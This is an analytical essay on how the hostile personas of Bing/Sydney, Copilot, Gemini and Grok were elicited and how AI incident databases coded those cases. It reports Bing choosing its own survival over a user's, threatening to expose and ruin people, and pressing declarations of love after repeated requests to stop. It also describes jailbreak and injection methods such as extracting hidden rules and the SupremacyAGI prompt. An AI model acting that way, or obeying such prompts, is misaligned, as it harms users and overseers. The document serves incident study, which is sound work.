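McGregor compares the chatbot to an actor following the "Yes, and" rule of improvised comedy, who accepts whatever premise a partner introduces and adds to it. In his view, a chatbot does much the same with the text it receives. He says Microsoft created Sydney with its hidden instructions, and Roose "made it Sydney noir" with the messages he added.

The wish to see images shows how this worked. Under one of its instructions, Bing doesn't include images in its replies because the chat box doesn't support them. When Roose asked in message 8 which ability Bing would like, it chose seeing images and videos, and gave the same reason in nearly the same words. After the Jung question, the wish became a possible part of its shadow self. Roose repeated it in message 16, and Bing's next reply included it in a list of demands, along with escaping the chat box. Roose's questions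 prompted two of the four steps that turned a formatting rule into a grievance, but he didn't request that grievance in any of them.

McGregor also counts the filter as a contributor. He infers that a separate program monitored the conversation and replaced some replies with a refusal. If Microsoft then fed the refusal back to the model as one of its own replies, the model would become less likely to continue with the dark topic, until Roose's further messages outweighed the refusal. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), which covers the product's safeguards, supports part of this. It describes classifiers that flag harmful text and can block a reply or divert the user to another topic, but it doesn't say whether the refusals went back into the model's input.

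The comparison to an improviser works less well in the love stage. An improviser who accepts each new premise should have accepted films as a topic and accepted that Roose was happily married. Bing instead replied that he was "not happily married" and that his Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. It copied the form of his sentences and reversed their meaning, as when it answered his promise that he wasn't in love with it by promising that he was.

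McGregor answers that this kind of conversation is common on the internet and that the earlier messages had primed Bing to get stuck in it. On this account, Bing continues the scene as a whole rather than accepting each statement in it. If the scene is an obsessive admirer talking to a married man, his protests are the other character's lines, and the likely continuation is more pleading. This account fits the transcript better, and it implies that a user can't get out by arguing, because arguing about love adds more text on the subject.

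Bing's own replies probably did more to keep the persona going than anything Roose typed. They were many times longer than his messages and, like them, became part of the model's input. Thirteen replies in a row, from message 46 to message 58, ended by asking in identical words whether he believed, trusted and liked it. Roose did not ask for this repetition in that stretch.

Bing's response about the rake is harder to explain, because the conversation by then contained more text about love than ever. Perhaps the mention of search mode changed the response, or the web search that followed did. According to Microsoft's April document, the model receives the top search results along with the user's message, the recent conversation and the metaprompt. A request for shopping advice would therefore have added text about rakes to the model's input, alongside the love speeches, whereas Bing's replies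 about films and programming languages show no sign of a search. This is a guess based on one success, and Roose didn't test it with a second search.

McGregor claims more than his account can support. He writes that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet can explain every reply. The last of these would cover any reply, including a friendly discussion of films. He also writes that the chatbot always selects the most likely output, which overlooks the random sampling of tokens. The same 61 messages might have led to different replies another time, so the transcript can't show how likely the declaration of love was. Measuring that would require experiments that repeat a conversation many times.

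### Did Bing forget its instructions?

Another explanation is that the conversation became too long. Willison says that in a long enough conversation Bing "completely forgets" that it is supposed to be a search engine, and that Microsoft hadn't tested what happened during a two-hour conversation. McGregor mentions a possible mechanism in a note at the end of his commentary. Such systems can process only a limited amount of text at once, and this conversation was so long that Bing had probably begun to drop some of it.

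If so, the dropped text was probably not the hidden instructions. In its declaration of love, Bing wrote that it was not a system that gives "informative, visual, logical and actionable" responses. That phrase comes from the instructions and doesn't appear earlier in the conversation. Unless the model had learned it in training, the instructions were still in its input at message 44. This is consistent with Microsoft's April description, in which the model receives the metaprompt each time but only the recent part of the conversation. The system may have worked differently in February.

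Bing could have lost the early, polite part of the exchange. Its instructions would still have been there, but most of the remaining conversation would have been about shadow selves, resentment of its makers and, later, love. Whether a chatbot lost its instructions or only the earlier conversation matters a little to someone coding the incident. Lost instructions are a technical fault with a fairly clear remedy, but a longer memory wouldn't necessarily fix a chatbot that still has its instructions and follows the mood of the conversation anyway.

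### How Roose and Microsoft explained it

Roose acknowledges that he pushed Bing "out of its comfort zone" in ways he thought might test the limits of what it was allowed to say, and that most users would ask for simpler things. He also admits that he could have closed the window or cleared the conversation during the love stage. He was still testing Bing then, but he stayed to see whether it would stop and return to ordinary search.

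Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that he didn't know why Bing had declared its love, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. Scott added that the further a user tries to "tease" a model down a hallucinatory path, the further it gets from reality. Teasing is a fair description of messages 15 to 28, but not of the request for help with a rake.

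In the same week, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on its first seven days of testing. The company didn't name Roose but mentioned that a few sessions had lasted two hours. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing can "become repetitive or be prompted/provoked" into replies that are unhelpful or not in the intended tone. It suggested that this happens because a long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes reflects the user's tone.

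Microsoft's use of "provoked" attributes some of the cause to the user, and the post adds that the problem "requires a lot of prompting". Roose's Jung question was his fifteenth message, but Bing's speech about wanting to be free and powerful came one message later, so it took only two messages on the subject to produce it. Bing could plausibly have been mirroring Roose's tone in the earlier stages, when he was confiding and sympathetic. Mirroring explains the love stage poorly, because he was amused, then uneasy, and never romantic. Confusion about which question to answer fits that stage better, and so does the word "repetitive", given the thirteen identical endings. Microsoft's sentence covers both halves of the conversation if "provoked" applies to only part of it.

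Three days after the conversation, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. It announced the limits in a second post with the same main title, *The new Bing & Edge*, and explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At the end of a session, users had to clear the conversation and start again.

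Microsoft soon began to raise the cap. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's announcement of 6 turns per session and 60 per day. That announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, also promised to test a setting that would let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. Microsoft later raised the limit per conversation from 20 turns to 30, according to its release notes.

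Roose's numbered messages show roughly what each cap would have prevented. With 5 turns, his conversation would have ended when he asked to see the rules. With 20, he would have got the speech about freedom but not the destructive acts. With 30, he would also have got the destructive acts and the quarrel about pushiness, but not the declaration of love. A cap therefore works better against a theme that builds up slowly than against a direct question about dark wishes, which a user can ask in the first message of a new session. In The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalls that Microsoft also installed new guardrails after his column appeared.

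Microsoft's later explanations differ in how much they attribute the problem to the user. The April document calls it "conversational drift" and attributes it to very long sessions, without mentioning provocation. Brad Smith, the company's president, put more weight on the user's questions, saying in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the chatbot "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting with a kind of conversation that Microsoft did not anticipate. Neither explanation mentions that the user spent the last part of those two hours asking to change the subject.

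### What Incident 477 records

The AI Incident Database entered the case as Incident 477, under the title *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users*. According to its one-sentence description, early testers reported Bing making up facts and emulating emotions "through an unintended persona" in extended conversations. The entry is dated to Roose's conversation and lists six reports, including his column and Microsoft's post on the 5-turn cap. The database lists Bing's threats to other users separately as Incident 503, which includes The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023).

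Software assigned the MIT codes, which give the entity as "AI", the intent as "unintentional", the timing as "post-deployment", and the type of risk as "overreliance and unsafe use". "Unintentional" is fair for the love stage, which neither Roose nor Microsoft wanted, but doubtful for the list of destructive acts, since Roose was trying to get one. The type of risk is odd because he relied on Bing only for advice on a rake, unless "unsafe use" refers to his questions.

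McGregor's advice conflicts with the "unintentional" label. He urges readers to view a chatbot's output as the intentional result of the person or company responsible for moderating it, because he considers it dangerous to assign responsibility to the chatbot. That rule is sensible for deciding who should answer for the output, but it would be wrong to use it for the intent entry, because it would record every failure as something the company meant to happen.

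The entry lists Microsoft as the harmed party, presumably because of the damage to its reputation. It doesn't list Roose, who wrote that the conversation unsettled him so much that he had trouble sleeping. Whether one night of poor sleep counts as psychological injury is debatable, but it is closer than reputational damage to the harm editors are supposed to look for under the database's current guide.

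The only hint of elicitation in the entry's title and description is the phrase "extended conversations", which tells readers that the conversations were long but not who steered them. It doesn't show that Roose asked about the chatbot's shadow self, or that the chatbot later declared its love when he asked about films. No single code for elicitation would fit the entry, because it covers several testers. One more sentence in the description would be enough to cover Roose's conversation: "One user asked about the chatbot's dark side and drew out destructive fantasies; it later declared its love for him and returned to the theme after four requests to change the subject."

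## Hostility without a request: Bing in 2023 and Gemini in 2024

Kevin Roose had sent Bing's chatbot 44 messages when it declared its love for him. In the same week, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, sent it one message and it called him a potential threat. It insulted other users after they asked about film times or showed it a news article. None of these users had asked for a hostile character, so a coder can rule out "requested". To choose among the other three degrees, the coder needs to know what each user typed, how long the conversation was and what the chatbot had read before it replied.

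### Von Hagen asks for an opinion

In early February 2023, von Hagen told Bing's chatbot that he was a developer at OpenAI, got it to print its hidden rules, and posted them on Twitter. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that five days later, after joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him.

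Von Hagen questioned the chatbot more than once, in different words, and Willison (2023), in *Bing*, quotes one message in full. In it, von Hagen gave his name and asked what the chatbot knew about him, what its "honest opinion" of him was, and which was more important, protecting its rules from manipulation by him or not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply mentioned his tweets about the rules. It called him curious and intelligent but also a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It said that its rules were more important than not harming him, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

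Von Hagen had asked the chatbot to choose, and the line about the rules was its answer, so "steered" is the right code for that line. The accusation is harder to code, because his message had already brought up manipulation. A more helpful case is another of his conversations, which he opened with only an introduction and the request for an honest opinion, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info*. The chatbot called him "a threat to my security and privacy" and accused him and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had also extracted the rules, of hacking its prompt. The reply included his birthday and the date he joined Twitter, so it had presumably looked him up again. That reply was triggered, because the question was ordinary and the grievance came from the search results.

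Von Hagen then asked whether the chatbot knew that he might have the skills to shut it down, and it warned him of legal consequences. When he said it was bluffing, it threatened to publish his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree. He was trying to provoke a quarrel by then, so the code changes to "steered" from his second message onwards. The most quoted line, which Tangermann reports in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, also answered a question. Von Hagen had asked whose survival was more important, and the chatbot said that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

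None of these questions appear in the tweet that made the case famous. Posting as marvinvonhagen (2023), he listed five hostile lines one after another, apparently taken from at least three different replies. Two or three of the lines were answers to leading questions, but someone who saw only the tweet would probably record all five as "unprompted".

### Does publishing the rules count as provocation?

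Elicitation in the broad sense includes what a user does before a conversation, so von Hagen's earlier conduct counts. It also passes the but-for test, because if he had never posted the rules, the chatbot's search would have found no such posts and it would have had little reason to call him a threat. One could also argue that he tricked the chatbot, knew it could search the web and had good reason to expect a reaction.

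But the earlier conversation reached the model only as text on the web. Nothing suggests that Bing carried anything over from one session to the next, and the same text was available in conversations with other users. When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot who had harmed it, it named Liu and von Hagen. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) mentions that Ben Thompson, a technology writer, got it to vow revenge on the German student who had uncovered its programming. These exchanges show that the chatbot could express the grievance without von Hagen's involvement, but not that it would have become hostile to him unprompted, since both users were steering it.

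Publishing something about a chatbot should not count as provoking it. If it did, every journalist who had criticised a chatbot, and every security researcher who had responsibly reported a flaw, would start each later conversation a step up the scale. Two people who typed the same question would then get different codes because of what one of them had earlier published or reported.

A coder should therefore enter "triggered" for the plain question and add that the search results described the user's earlier publication of the system prompt. This records his conduct without treating it as part of the request. The coding would change if he had published the rules to see how the chatbot would react, because the tweet and the question would then belong to one attempt. Time's description of a joke among friends suggests he had no such purpose, though it relies on his own account.

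### A film, an article and a support forum

A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool, England (Fortune, 2023). The chatbot replied that the film would come out on 16 December 2022 and that this date was in the future, even though it gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it said the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus.

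Willison's excerpts include 12 messages from the user, but he calls them highlights, so the full conversation may be longer. The chatbot first became openly hostile after the eighth message, in which the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", and replied that the user was wasting its time. By the end, it called the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and offered a button with a ready-made apology.

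The user typed nothing ruder than that eighth message. Correcting a search engine's mistake about the year is ordinary use, so the case counts as triggered. There is no sign that the chatbot had read anything about itself. Willison thought the screenshots were probably real because they resembled other examples and the user's comment history looked genuine.

In *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (Edwards, 2023), the Reddit user mirobin describes asking the chatbot whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions), waiting for it to say no, and then telling it to read Ars Technica's report on Liu, which described such an attack on the chatbot. The chatbot became "very hostile", invented articles to prove that the report was a hoax, and eventually ended the chat. When mirobin repeated the conversation, the chatbot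 was more civil and only disagreed with the article.

Ars Technica had two other people run similar prompts, and the wording of the replies varied slightly each time. The chatbot sometimes accepted part of the article and at other times denied being a language model. When a user told it that the source was reliable, it became more defensive and blamed someone who wanted to harm it. At least two of the published transcripts came from von Hagen, so the testers weren't chosen at random, but several runs with the same general result are still better evidence than one screenshot.

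It is unclear how long mirobin's first conversation lasted. "Steered" fits it because mirobin led the chatbot to deny something and then confronted it with proof that it was wrong. The repeat is more clearly steered, since by then mirobin knew what was likely to happen. A conversation in which a user innocently asked for a summary of the same article would be a triggered case.

The oldest complaint predates ChatGPT. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after being compared with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta grew more aggressive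 during the exchange, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it.

The comparison with Sophia was probably a trigger, and the swearing steered what followed. Both codes should be marked "potential" because Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and the evidence is text that Gupta chose to post. Willison (2023) notes that the forum has since gone offline, leaving an archived copy. The post describes the same habits months before anyone could have copied them from the news, which supports its authenticity. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that a second forum user also wanted the chatbot removed or "fixed completely". The support agent didn't seem to know what either user was talking about.

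Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had been testing in India since late 2020. The Indian case may therefore involve a different model from the one von Hagen used, so linking the two as "related incidents" is safer than treating them as variants.

### Testing Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft blamed Bing's hostility on sessions of 15 or more questions in which users had "prompted/provoked" the chatbot. The table shows how early the tone changed in six conversations, including one that The Washington Post published.

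| Conversation | User messages before the tone changed | What the chatbot had read | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen, with the choice between rules and harm | 1 | Search results on him and on Bing Chat | Steered |
| Von Hagen, plain question | 1 | Probably search results on him | Triggered, then steered |
| Date dispute | At least 8 | Nothing about itself, as far as the excerpts show | Triggered |
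| mirobin and the article | Unclear | A report on an attack against it | Steered |
| Gupta in India | Unclear | Nothing known | Triggered, then steered (both potential) |
| The Washington Post | 14 | Search results on Kevin Roose | Steered, lightly |

A hostile reply to a first message can't be blamed on forgotten instructions, and it shows that hostility doesn't require a long session. An Associated Press reporter also didn't need a long session to provoke Bing. In the agency's story, carried by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the chatbot became defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes. The comparison with Hitler came later, in a long conversation.

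In The Washington Post's *The new Bing told our reporter it ‘can feel or think things’* (2023), the chatbot stays cheerful for 13 messages, even when the reporter asks it to speak as if it had no rules. It first complains in reply to message 14, and by message 16 it says it feels "betrayed and angry". This timing could support Microsoft's view that conversation length mattered, but message 14 also asks for the chatbot's opinion of Roose, and the reply shows the first web search of the conversation. The chatbot then complains that Roose wrote about a private conversation. Because the search came just as the conversation was getting long, we can't tell from this transcript whether the length or the search results mattered. Von Hagen's one-message conversations had the search results without the length.

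Provocation explains the hostility a little better than conversation length does, if the term is defined broadly. A commenter under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, thought that the chatbot was reasonably polite until a user started an argument or it retrieved something. That fits the table better than Microsoft's post does. It also fits an example from the LessWrong post that the blogger TheZvi includes in *AI #1*, a review of that week. A user asked for a translation, and the chatbot found the original text online, refused, and protested that it was not sick or violent. Neither this user nor Curious_Evolver, who was right about the year, had provoked the chatbot in the ordinary sense.

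Retrieval sometimes helped. Thompson, whom TheZvi quotes, found that a web search usually brought the chatbot back to its ordinary manner, which fits what happened when Roose asked about rakes. The effect probably depended on whether the search results described Sydney. Pages about von Hagen or Roose did so at length in February 2023, but pages about garden tools did not.

Long sessions may still have raised the odds of a hostile reply, even though some hostile replies came in short conversations. These cases are also ones that users thought worth posting. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, called them "literally a handful" in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. He may well have been right that they were rare, but that doesn't explain what caused them, and a hostile reply to an ordinary question is still a fault in the system even if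 it is rare.

Microsoft's remedies went beyond the problem of long conversations, which it had given as its explanation. The limit of five turns would have ended the date dispute before it turned nasty, but it would not have affected von Hagen's first message. Willison noticed that the chatbot also began refusing to discuss itself at the same time. That rule covers mirobin's article and much of The Washington Post's conversation, and it makes little sense if length was the only problem.

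Microsoft may also have known more than it said publicly. Mikhail Parakhin, a manager on the Bing team, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", as another LessWrong commenter quotes him. Gupta's post contradicts that, and The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company had spent months trying to fix such replies. As with DAN, this is relevant to what the company should have foreseen but doesn't change the cause field.

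### What Incident 503 leaves out

The AI Incident Database filed von Hagen's case as Incident 503, with seven reports. The description says that users "such as the person who revealed its built-in initial prompts" reported death threats, sometimes from "an unintended persona". It mentions what von Hagen had done a week earlier but omits what he asked the chatbot, including both the plain question and the leading ones. This makes the chatbot's reply look like retaliation and makes it harder to judge whether his questions elicited it.

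"Death threats" is also too strong for von Hagen's part of the incident. The line about survival comes closest, but it was conditional and answered a question he had asked. The entry lists him among those harmed, although he told Time that he didn't feel personally at risk from Bing at that point.

It also lists Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. The chatbot told him that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the message, and he posted a screen recording. Time quotes the threat but none of Lazar's messages, so nobody could tell from its report how much he provoked the chatbot, if at all. The user's messages can matter a great deal. TheZvi describes another user whose screenshots show the chatbot calling him a rude liar. He had in fact lied to it about who he was and claimed to have superpowers.

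### Gemini tells a student to die

The Bing cases all include something that could have provoked the chatbot, even if only a correction. In November 2024, CBS News reported a case much more like that of the pupil with his fractions. Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini chatbot for coursework, with his sister beside him. Gemini replied to one of his questions with a short message that addressed him as "human", told him he was a burden on society, and asked him to die. He told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day.

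The conversation was available through a public link on Gemini's site, so readers could see what came before Gemini's hostile message. Reddy had asked about the problems of older people, including retirement income, elder abuse and memory. His last message had two true-or-false questions from a quiz, one about children raised in households headed by grandparents and the other about whether people's social networks expand as they age. He hadn't insulted Gemini, asked about its feelings or asked it to play a role.

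Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar replies. "Non-sensical" is an odd word for a message that was grammatical, consistent and aimed at the reader. Google gave no cause in the statement and appears not to have published a detailed explanation since, so most of what outsiders know about the case still comes from that month's log.

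Some readers of the log suspected that Reddy had staged the exchange. Users could create custom versions of Gemini, called Gems, with standing instructions that might not appear in the visible conversation. Others noticed the stray word "Listen" in his last message and wondered whether it marked a voice recording missing from the log.

The voice theory is weak. "Listen" appears between a question number and the question, near other leftover web page text such as the number of points. Online quizzes often have a button there that reads the question aloud, and copying the page also copies the button's label. A hidden instruction is harder to rule out. The link to Google's site makes a doctored screenshot very unlikely, but it doesn't show every setting behind the conversation.

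Google's statement is the best evidence against a hoax. The company could presumably examine its own records, and it had a strong reason to mention a custom instruction if it had found one. Instead, it called the reply a failure of the model. But Google didn't say what it had checked, so a hoax is improbable but still possible.

The coursework itself might have triggered Gemini's message. Text about ageing often discusses burdens on families and society, and some of Reddy's questions concerned abuse, so the model could have drifted into abusive language. But almost any topic can be connected to a hostile reply once the reply is known. A fairer test is whether someone who had read only the earlier conversation would have expected a hostile reply. By mid-February 2023, anyone following the news could have guessed that Bing might react badly to an article about its own weaknesses, but nobody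 would have guessed that Gemini would react badly to a quiz on grandparents. "Unprompted" is therefore the better code for Gemini's message, marked "potential" because there are settings that outsiders haven't seen.

### What an "unprompted" code needs

A single message can prove that a persona was "requested", such as a screenshot of a user asking for a villain. To show that it was "unprompted", a coder has to rule out a prompt anywhere in the input, and the visible messages are only part of that input. Bing's reply to von Hagen's plain question would look unprompted to a coder who didn't know that Bing had just searched for his name.

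| Evidence | Strongest code it supports |
|---|---|
| A screenshot of the reply alone | None, or a guess marked "potential" |
| A screenshot with the user's last message | "Triggered" or "unprompted", marked "potential" |
| A full log on the provider's own site | "Unprompted", still marked "potential" |
| The full log, plus account settings, saved memory, attachments and any pages the system retrieved | "Unprompted", marked "known" |

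Account settings matter because they can contain standing instructions the user wrote weeks before the conversation, and saved memory matters because an earlier quarrel may affect a later, unrelated request. Pasted text and attachments can contain instructions that the user never noticed. If those instructions caused the behaviour, the case would be triggered rather than requested, because the user didn't seek it.

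A user can supply some of this by exporting the conversation and photographing the settings page. The provider usually holds the rest, including the exact model version and the system prompt. Editors who work from press reports can't demand any of it, and a company has little reason to volunteer a log that proves its chatbot threatened someone without provocation. Most "unprompted" entries will therefore stay "potential", including some that are true. A coder shouldn't move such a case to "steered" just because the proof is incomplete, since that would record a provocation without evidence.

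## When the company blames the user: Copilot in 2024 and Grok in 2025

A provider seldom publishes the log of a conversation that went wrong, but it may still tell reporters that the user caused the problem. Microsoft blamed users in February 2024, after its Copilot chatbot (formerly the Bing chatbot) demanded worship, taunted users and told a man that he might have nothing to live for. Elon Musk made a similar claim in July 2025, after Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, praised Hitler. Both claims were partly true, and a coder has to work out which part, often within days and without the logs.

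### Three Copilot episodes and one explanation

Copilot demanded worship in response to a message that users had shared on Reddit for at least a month, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it*. The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024) reports that users told Copilot the law required all humans to worship it and call it SupremacyAGI. Copilot adopted the persona and threatened users with surveillance and capture. Windows Central reports that Copilot also listed prison and a mind-controlling implant as punishments for refusing.

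"Requested" is the right code because the message supplies the character's name, its rank and everyone's duty to obey it, about as much as the DAN prompts supplied. Threats against the disobedient follow naturally from such a role. The message doesn't literally tell Copilot to play a tyrant, but presents the tyrant as a fact. The version in IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* opens with the user asking whether they may still use the old name. Microsoft told the news site Futurism that the replies were "an exploit, not a feature", a comment quoted by The Daily Dot.

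The emoji episode began with a different Reddit post. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, then told the user that it didn't care whether they lived or died.

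"Steered, potential" is a better code for this case than "triggered". The user asked for consideration and got cruelty, which suggests "triggered", but the user's own message contained emojis and claimed that seeing three of them would be fatal, and the post's title began "was messing around with this prompt". If someone who really had such a condition asked for plain text and got the same reply, the code would be "triggered".

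For *‘Take this as a threat’*, a Digital Trends reporter tried variations of the emoji request 20 or more times. Copilot sometimes used an emoji at the end of its first paragraph despite the request, and each time it did, the rest of the reply got worse. In one run it called itself the user's tormentor. When it used no emoji, this didn't happen. When he mentioned only "great distress", Copilot still used emojis but mostly apologised. It also coped well when he banned commas or asked for nothing but exclamation marks.

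The reporter was using Copilot's Creative mode, which uses a lot of emojis, so Microsoft's own setting was probably part of the cause. After the first slip, the text the model had to continue contained a plea, a promise and a broken promise. It could plausibly continue with either a grovelling assistant or a malicious one. The continuations seemed to get darker as the medical claims became more extreme, which gives Microsoft's explanation some support. The reporter agreed that he and the Reddit users were trying to break Copilot and that ordinary users shouldn't come across such replies.

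Colin Fraser, a data scientist, published a conversation in which he asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he didn't, and ended with a devil emoji. Microsoft said such behaviour was "limited to a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted" to get past its safety systems, and that people using the service as intended would not see it. Fraser told Davalos and Bass he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky".

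The whole conversation supports neither of them completely. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*, whose reporter reviewed it, reports that Fraser, too, opened by asking Copilot to avoid emojis, which he said gave him panic attacks. Copilot used emojis in all six of its replies and claimed to be a human prankster. At one point Fraser asked more than two dozen questions in a single message. He also implied that Copilot had already said it considered itself the Joker, the Batman villain, though he had never asked it about the character.

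| Episode | What the user supplied | Code |
|---|---|---|
| SupremacyAGI | The character's name, its rank and a duty to worship it | Requested |
| Emoji request on Reddit | A plea for restraint, with an extreme medical claim | Steered, potential |
| Fraser, on the Joker | A false premise that named the character | Steered, close to requested |
| Fraser, on ending it all | A question that a distressed person might ask, in a conversation with signs of baiting | Steered, potential |

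The last code depends on the order of the messages. If Fraser asked about ending it all before he tried to confuse Copilot, only the emoji request came before that question, and "triggered" becomes a plausible code.

Microsoft's explanation fits SupremacyAGI well. It fits the emoji request only in part, because someone did craft the message, but asking a chatbot to leave out emojis is an odd way to bypass its safeguards. It fits Fraser's question worst. He was probably testing the chatbot, but people in distress do ask such questions, so a company can't treat his as outside intended use, and the reply was a safeguard failure either way.

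### How three stories became one

Some press reports mixed up the episodes. The Daily Dot treated the emoji request as a separate incident, but Windows Central described the user who made it as another user "exploring the SupremacyAGI prompt". The headline of TweakTown's *Microsoft responds its AI telling a user with PTSD* has the PTSD user receiving the reply about suicide that Fraser got. The mistake was easy to make, given how Fraser had opened his conversation, but the confusion made an explanation suited to one episode seem to cover all of them.

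The OECD's automated monitor has three entries on the affair, each with a summary and justification written by software. *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* covers both the worship persona and the user with PTSD. It justifies the label "AI Incident" by saying that someone "maliciously manipulated" Copilot, that this was a "malfunction or misuse", and that users had received threatening messages. "Maliciously" is hard to support, since the news reports describe people sharing strange replies, not trying to hurt anyone. Harm is also doubtful for anyone who pasted in the worship prompt to see the threats.

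OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) gives prompt injection as the cause in its summary. The term may have come from Davalos and Bass, who used it to explain Microsoft's claim, as it doesn't appear in the statement they quote. The entry's justification adds that at least one user reported harmful replies without such manipulation, "confirming the AI system's role in causing harm". This implies that a provoked reply would have left the system's role unconfirmed. Under the but-for test, the system is a cause whether or not the user provoked the reply.

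OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) instead contrasts Microsoft's claim with reports of harm in "standard interactions", and attributes the harm to a malfunction or a failure to maintain guardrails. The monitor's three entries therefore attribute events in the same few days to manipulation, mostly manipulation, and malfunction. The entries do not each cover one episode, and all three have the same label and list the same types of harm, psychological and reputational. Whether the software described the events as provoked affected its explanation but not its classification. The discrepancy would therefore mislead a researcher who sorts incidents by cause, and someone who only counts them would not notice it.

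### What users asked Grok

Grok replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when someone tags it in a post. Its input includes other posts in the thread as well as the question, so the provocation can come from someone other than the person asking.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reconstructs the events of 8 July 2025. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok responded with posts claiming that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. A user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. Another asked why he would be effective, and Grok described the measures of the Holocaust with approval. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

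No user told Grok to play a Nazi in these questions. The question about a historical figure was leading, and the follow-up invited a similar answer, so users steered both replies. The remarks about surnames are better coded as "triggered, potential", because the troll's post was in the discussion and the known messages don't show a user pressing for antisemitism at that point. According to CBS News, Grok several times admitted its apparent mistake about Steinberg, who seems not to have existed, and then resumed its antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. A coder should add "persisted after correction", much as with Bing's declarations of love to Kevin Roose.

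### Four days of explanations

On the evening of 8 July, xAI posted its first statement through the Grok account. In the statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI promised to remove the posts and said it had acted to ban hate speech. The company named no cause but thanked users for helping it see where "training could be improved". Czopek reports that about an hour earlier, Grok itself had blamed "an earlier model iteration".

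The next day Musk replied "Exactly" to a user who claimed that someone had prompted the hate speech, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager’*. He added that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* interpreted this as an attempt to blame rogue users. In a later post quoted by PC Gamer, Musk changed his explanation to a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok.

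xAI published a much fuller account late on Friday, 11 July. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company had changed some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the change had added old instructions to what Grok received. xAI said it ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove or alter one part at a time to see whether the behaviour goes away. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. In xAI's account, these led Grok to reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings" in a thread, including hate speech.

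| Date | Explanation | Cause a coder might have entered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, Grok | Error by an earlier model iteration | An outdated model |
| 8 July, xAI | None, but a mention of training | Training, "potential" |
| 9 July, Musk | Too compliant with users' prompts | Users' manipulation |
| Soon afterwards, Musk | A system prompt regression that allowed manipulation | Instructions and users |
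| 11 July, xAI | A code change that added old instructions, which amplified users' posts | Instructions, with users contributing |

A coder who wrote the record on 8 July would probably have blamed the model or its training, but xAI later described the faulty code as "independent of the underlying language model", according to a press account on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A coder who waited a day and relied on Musk would have blamed users. Either record would have misled anyone trying to prevent a repeat, since retraining the model or banning trolls would have left the three lines in place.

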